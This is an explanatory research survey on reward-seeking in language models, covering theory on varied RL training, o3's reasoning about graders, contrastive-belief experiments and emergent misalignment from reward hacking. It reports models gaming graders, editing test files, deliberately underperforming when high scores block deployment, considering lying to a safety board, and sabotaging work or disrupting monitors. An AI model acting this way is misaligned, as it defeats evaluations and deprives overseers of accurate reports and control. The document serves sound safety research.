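*Reward-seeking* means forming a belief about what a grader will reward and acting on it. A model can also learn a rewarded habit without any such belief. For example, it might add a skip marker to every difficult test only because rollouts with that marker scored well. A reward-seeker would stop adding the marker once it believed that skipped tests no longer counted, and would look for whatever did count.

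In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example from a version of OpenAI's o3 that had not yet had safety training. They asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking often occur together, but neither implies the other. The model that skips tests out of habit is hacking its reward without reasoning about reward. A reward-seeker with a good grader may do exactly what its designers want as long as the grader is present.

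A reward-seeker may want approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal, such as keeping its developers from changing its goals. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking because the two look the same during grading. They are very different adversaries, though. A model that wants approval for its own sake works against its designers only where the grader disagrees with them, while one that wants approval as a means has a reason to behave well only until grading stops.

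### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Training doesn't necessarily produce reward-seeking. In principle, a model could memorize a good action for every training task without forming an idea of reward. *Physics of RL* uses its toy model to work out when training should produce reward-seeking anyway.

The model sorts rollouts into two kinds. In a share $p$ of them, the policy reasons about reward before it acts, and it earns $s_R$ on average. In the rest, it relies on skills specific to the task and earns $s_L$. The average reward is therefore

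$$p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$$

and its slope with respect to the log-odds of $p$ is $p(1-p)(s_R - s_L)$. Training pushes toward reward-seeking as long as reward-seeking earns more.

Both kinds of skill also improve with practice, in proportion to how often the policy uses them, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. On a single task, if reward-seeking is rare at first, the local skill gets nearly all the practice and may catch up before reward-seeking has spread. The two then earn the same reward, and reward-seeking no longer has an advantage. Reward-seeking can still spread before that happens if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves much faster.

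Training on more tasks favors reward-seeking over local skills if reward-seeking carries over better from one task to another. Asking what the tests check is useful both for sorting a list and for writing a database query, while knowing how to sort a list helps little with the query. Suppose that training on one task boosts reward-seeking on every other task by a tenth as much as on the task itself, but boosts local skills on the other tasks by only a hundredth as much. With 101 tasks, reward-seeking then grows 11 times as fast as it would with one task, and local skills grow only twice as fast.

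In the simulations, even a very rare tendency to seek reward took over if training was varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability required multiplying the number of tasks by roughly the same factor. When the tasks also differed from one another, reward-seeking still gained from variety if it earned more on average and carried over at least as well as direct skills did. This is awkward for developers, who usually correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson by training it on more varied examples.

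The toy model simplifies by assuming that improving at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve reward-seeking, and that every rollout is either purely ordinary task-solving or purely reward-seeking. A commenter objected that it also assumes no downside to learning to seek reward. If reward-seeking only works by drawing on local skill, a policy might do better to improve that skill directly. The commenter also noted that arithmetic carries over between tasks, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Training on varied tasks should favor general abilities of every kind, including those that don't involve seeking reward.

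A trait can also spread without raising the score. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*. A trait that happens to occur in high-scoring rollouts becomes more common along with whatever made them score well. If the rollouts with the best code also happen to mention graders, training on code will make the model mention graders more often, whether or not those mentions helped.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a common framework for such arguments. Its "trait selection decomposition" quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It starts from how often a trait appears and is used to work out which pressures changed that rate. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could show whether variety favors reward-seeking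 in language models, a claim that the toy model supports only with simulations.

A high reward doesn't reveal the motive behind a behavior. *Puria's Shortform* (2026) describes a framework in which high reward makes a behavior more skillful and strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations. If a wish to help the user and a wish to please the grader would lead to the same code, training reinforces whichever one produced it.

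### What o3 wrote about its graders

The best evidence from a commercial training run comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), in which OpenAI examined a part of o3's training that aimed only to improve capabilities, before any safety training. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario.

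Metagaming became more common as training went on, in tests of both alignment and engineering skill. The share of alignment-test rollouts in which o3 wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tasks. In one scenario, metagaming increased steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. The model also searched its surroundings more often for a grader it assumed was there.

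One scenario asks the model to fill in a private survey about the powers it would like, then give a copy to a safety board that may refuse to grant them. In one rollout, o3 reasoned that it could lie to the board, which had no way to check the copy, but then reasoned that a hidden evaluation might compare the copy with the original. Reasoning about oversight increased during training, but the rate of misaligned actions in this scenario started high and ended about the same.

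In another scenario, OpenAI told the model that scoring above some threshold would block its deployment, and the model talked about being evaluated more often as training went on. There was no such increase when OpenAI said that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. The model was evidently doing more than repeating a stock phrase, since its reasoning depended on the consequences of the score.

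Later alignment training had uneven effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent of rollouts. In the scenario where a high score blocks deployment, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. In a scenario about falsifying safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether these last drops occurred because the model had acquired better reasons or because it had stopped writing down the old ones.

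Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of its staff's coding conversations and 0.03 percent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. Under the average-case framing, the answer to the fifth test is that models seldom reason about their graders. This is about right for everyday conversations but wrong for the tests that matter most to safety.

### Changing what the model believes about its grader

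A model can write about its grader and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite results from Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Højmark's team tests models without reading their reasoning, by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behavior changes.

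In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers fine-tuned a copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages in which graders reward one style of Python code, such as building a list in a single compact expression, while users prefer the opposite, an explicit loop. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader likes, the model follows the grader over the user.

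The opposing preference is essential because when the researchers implanted only one belief at a time in early experiments, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A helpful model could reasonably assume that users like whatever graders reward. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt also doesn't work well, because models may think it's a trap. In one case, GPT-5.5 chose the user's style because it thought it was being tested.

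Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 from different stages of the capabilities run, with 36 fine-tuned copies of each. Over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices in conflicts between two of those other three authorities changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

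They then replaced code style with honesty. In this task, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the work without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

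The difference in log-odds is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. In both columns, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading about a ruthless grader, so believing in such a grader did not make an honest model dishonest. Its behavior changed in the other condition, where it mostly kept its promise even though the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The pattern also held in the log-falsification scenario.

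The method also picked out models that cheat. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On one style of code, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, which had taken to cheating less readily, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

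All the evidence of a rising trend comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo's training may not have taught it to seek reward, or the implanted beliefs may not have influenced it when it wrote code. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and warned that this would make a null result on a new model ambiguous.

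### From cheating to sabotage

Following a grader against the designers' wishes is a limited form of opposition. Sabotage is a much stronger one, and there is some evidence that training can produce it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) told models about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents. They then trained the models in some of Anthropic's coding environments that were vulnerable to these exploits. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned in situations unrelated to passing tests.

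Nobody had rewarded any of this. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when one narrow fault spreads into general bad behavior. If cheating reliably caused this, training on a flawed grader would produce models that oppose their developers as a by-product, as the strongest adversarial claim holds.

Attempts to repeat the finding have had less clear results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and competition programming problems. They used the three exploits that Beigi and colleagues also studied. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to cheat in most settings. When only the documents described them, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

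Misbehavior spread unevenly. The overall rate below is an average over six tests, of which the table shows two.

| Model | Source of the exploits | Overall | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
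| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |

In the most misaligned of these runs, a single test contributes 10.8 of the 12.8 points. A general turn against people should show up more evenly across tests. That model's increase is also uncertain, because an otherwise identical run without exploits drifted slightly toward misalignment too.

Several differences in setup could explain the weaker spread. Anthropic used its own Claude models and training environments, neither of which outsiders can examine. Golechha and colleagues used models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, and suspect that larger ones might behave differently. The same few exploits worked on all their programming problems, so the models could memorize a trick without learning anything more general. They also corrected the scoring of the six tests, which had sometimes counted gibberish or a misread question as misaligned,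 and this correction alone would lower the rates.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found no increase in misalignment from the synthetic documents before reinforcement learning began, but Golechha and colleagues found an increase in two of their four models. Golechha and colleagues trained on the documents alone, while Anthropic mixed them with ordinary text in some versions. If the documents increased a model's misalignment, some of its later misbehavior may come from training on text about cheating rather than from cheating during reinforcement learning.

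When trained with a penalty on KL divergence, Olmo 32B still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning unexpectedly described an honest attempt at the problem. The model was less misaligned in these runs than in runs where it reasoned openly about the exploit. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the silent cheating was closer to memorization. If so, a model that describes its cheating may have learned a more general lesson than one that doesn't, though its cheating is easier to catch.

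A second replication had results closer to the original's. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that reward hacking increased misalignment whether the models had learned of the exploits from prompts or from documents, with four or five training runs per setting. Making the environments robust reduced the misalignment, as did *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt presents the exploit as acceptable, so that a model that cheats is not disobeying. The researchers also tried to get the same protection with synthetic documents meant to change what the models believed. The models behaved as if they had absorbed the new belief, but the misalignment still spread.

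OpenAI ran a few of the same tests on part of its o3 run and saw no misaligned behavior or sign of the villainous persona that often accompanies emergent misalignment. But successful reward hacking was very rare in that part of the run, so there was little cheating that could have led to other misbehavior.

### Shortcuts or opposition

On a deflationary reading, a model cheats because cheating is an easy way to score well, not to oppose anyone. The success of inoculation prompts fits this reading, since the model performs the same exploits and earns the same reward but misbehaves less elsewhere if its instructions allowed the exploits. On this reading, the damage comes from learning to defy instructions, which developers can avoid teaching. Wu and Tang's measurements inside their models also fit, because they tracked shortcut-taking more closely than deception.

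Habit alone doesn't explain everything. Beigi and colleagues' models could predict the grader and explain exploits before they used them widely, and the late version of o3 followed what it believed the grader wanted, even when researchers swapped this with what it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehavior as somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to *fitness-seeking*, its term for a family of motives centered on doing well in training and evaluations. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of these motives, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

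Researchers could test whether a model cheats out of habit or to seek reward by applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to exploits instead of code style. They would use documents to teach a cheating model that overwriting the tests no longer earns reward. A reward-seeking model would stop overwriting them at once and might try something else, while a model acting out of habit would continue until further training removed the habit.

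Opposition is harder to detect. A model that opposes its designers should sometimes work against them even when it expects to lose reward. The late version of o3 mostly did what it expected to be rewarded for, keeping its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A model that wants reward would behave this way, but so would a model that was protecting some other goal and expected to be graded. To tell these apart, researchers would have to watch a model that believes nobody is grading it, which is becoming more difficult as models get better at recognizing tests.

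The theory about variety is easier to check. Developers could train copies of one model with the same amount of computation, some on a few kinds of task and some on many, and measure reward-seeking in each copy at intervals. If the copies trained on many kinds of task did not seek reward more than the others, the main theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking from larger training runs would be much weaker.
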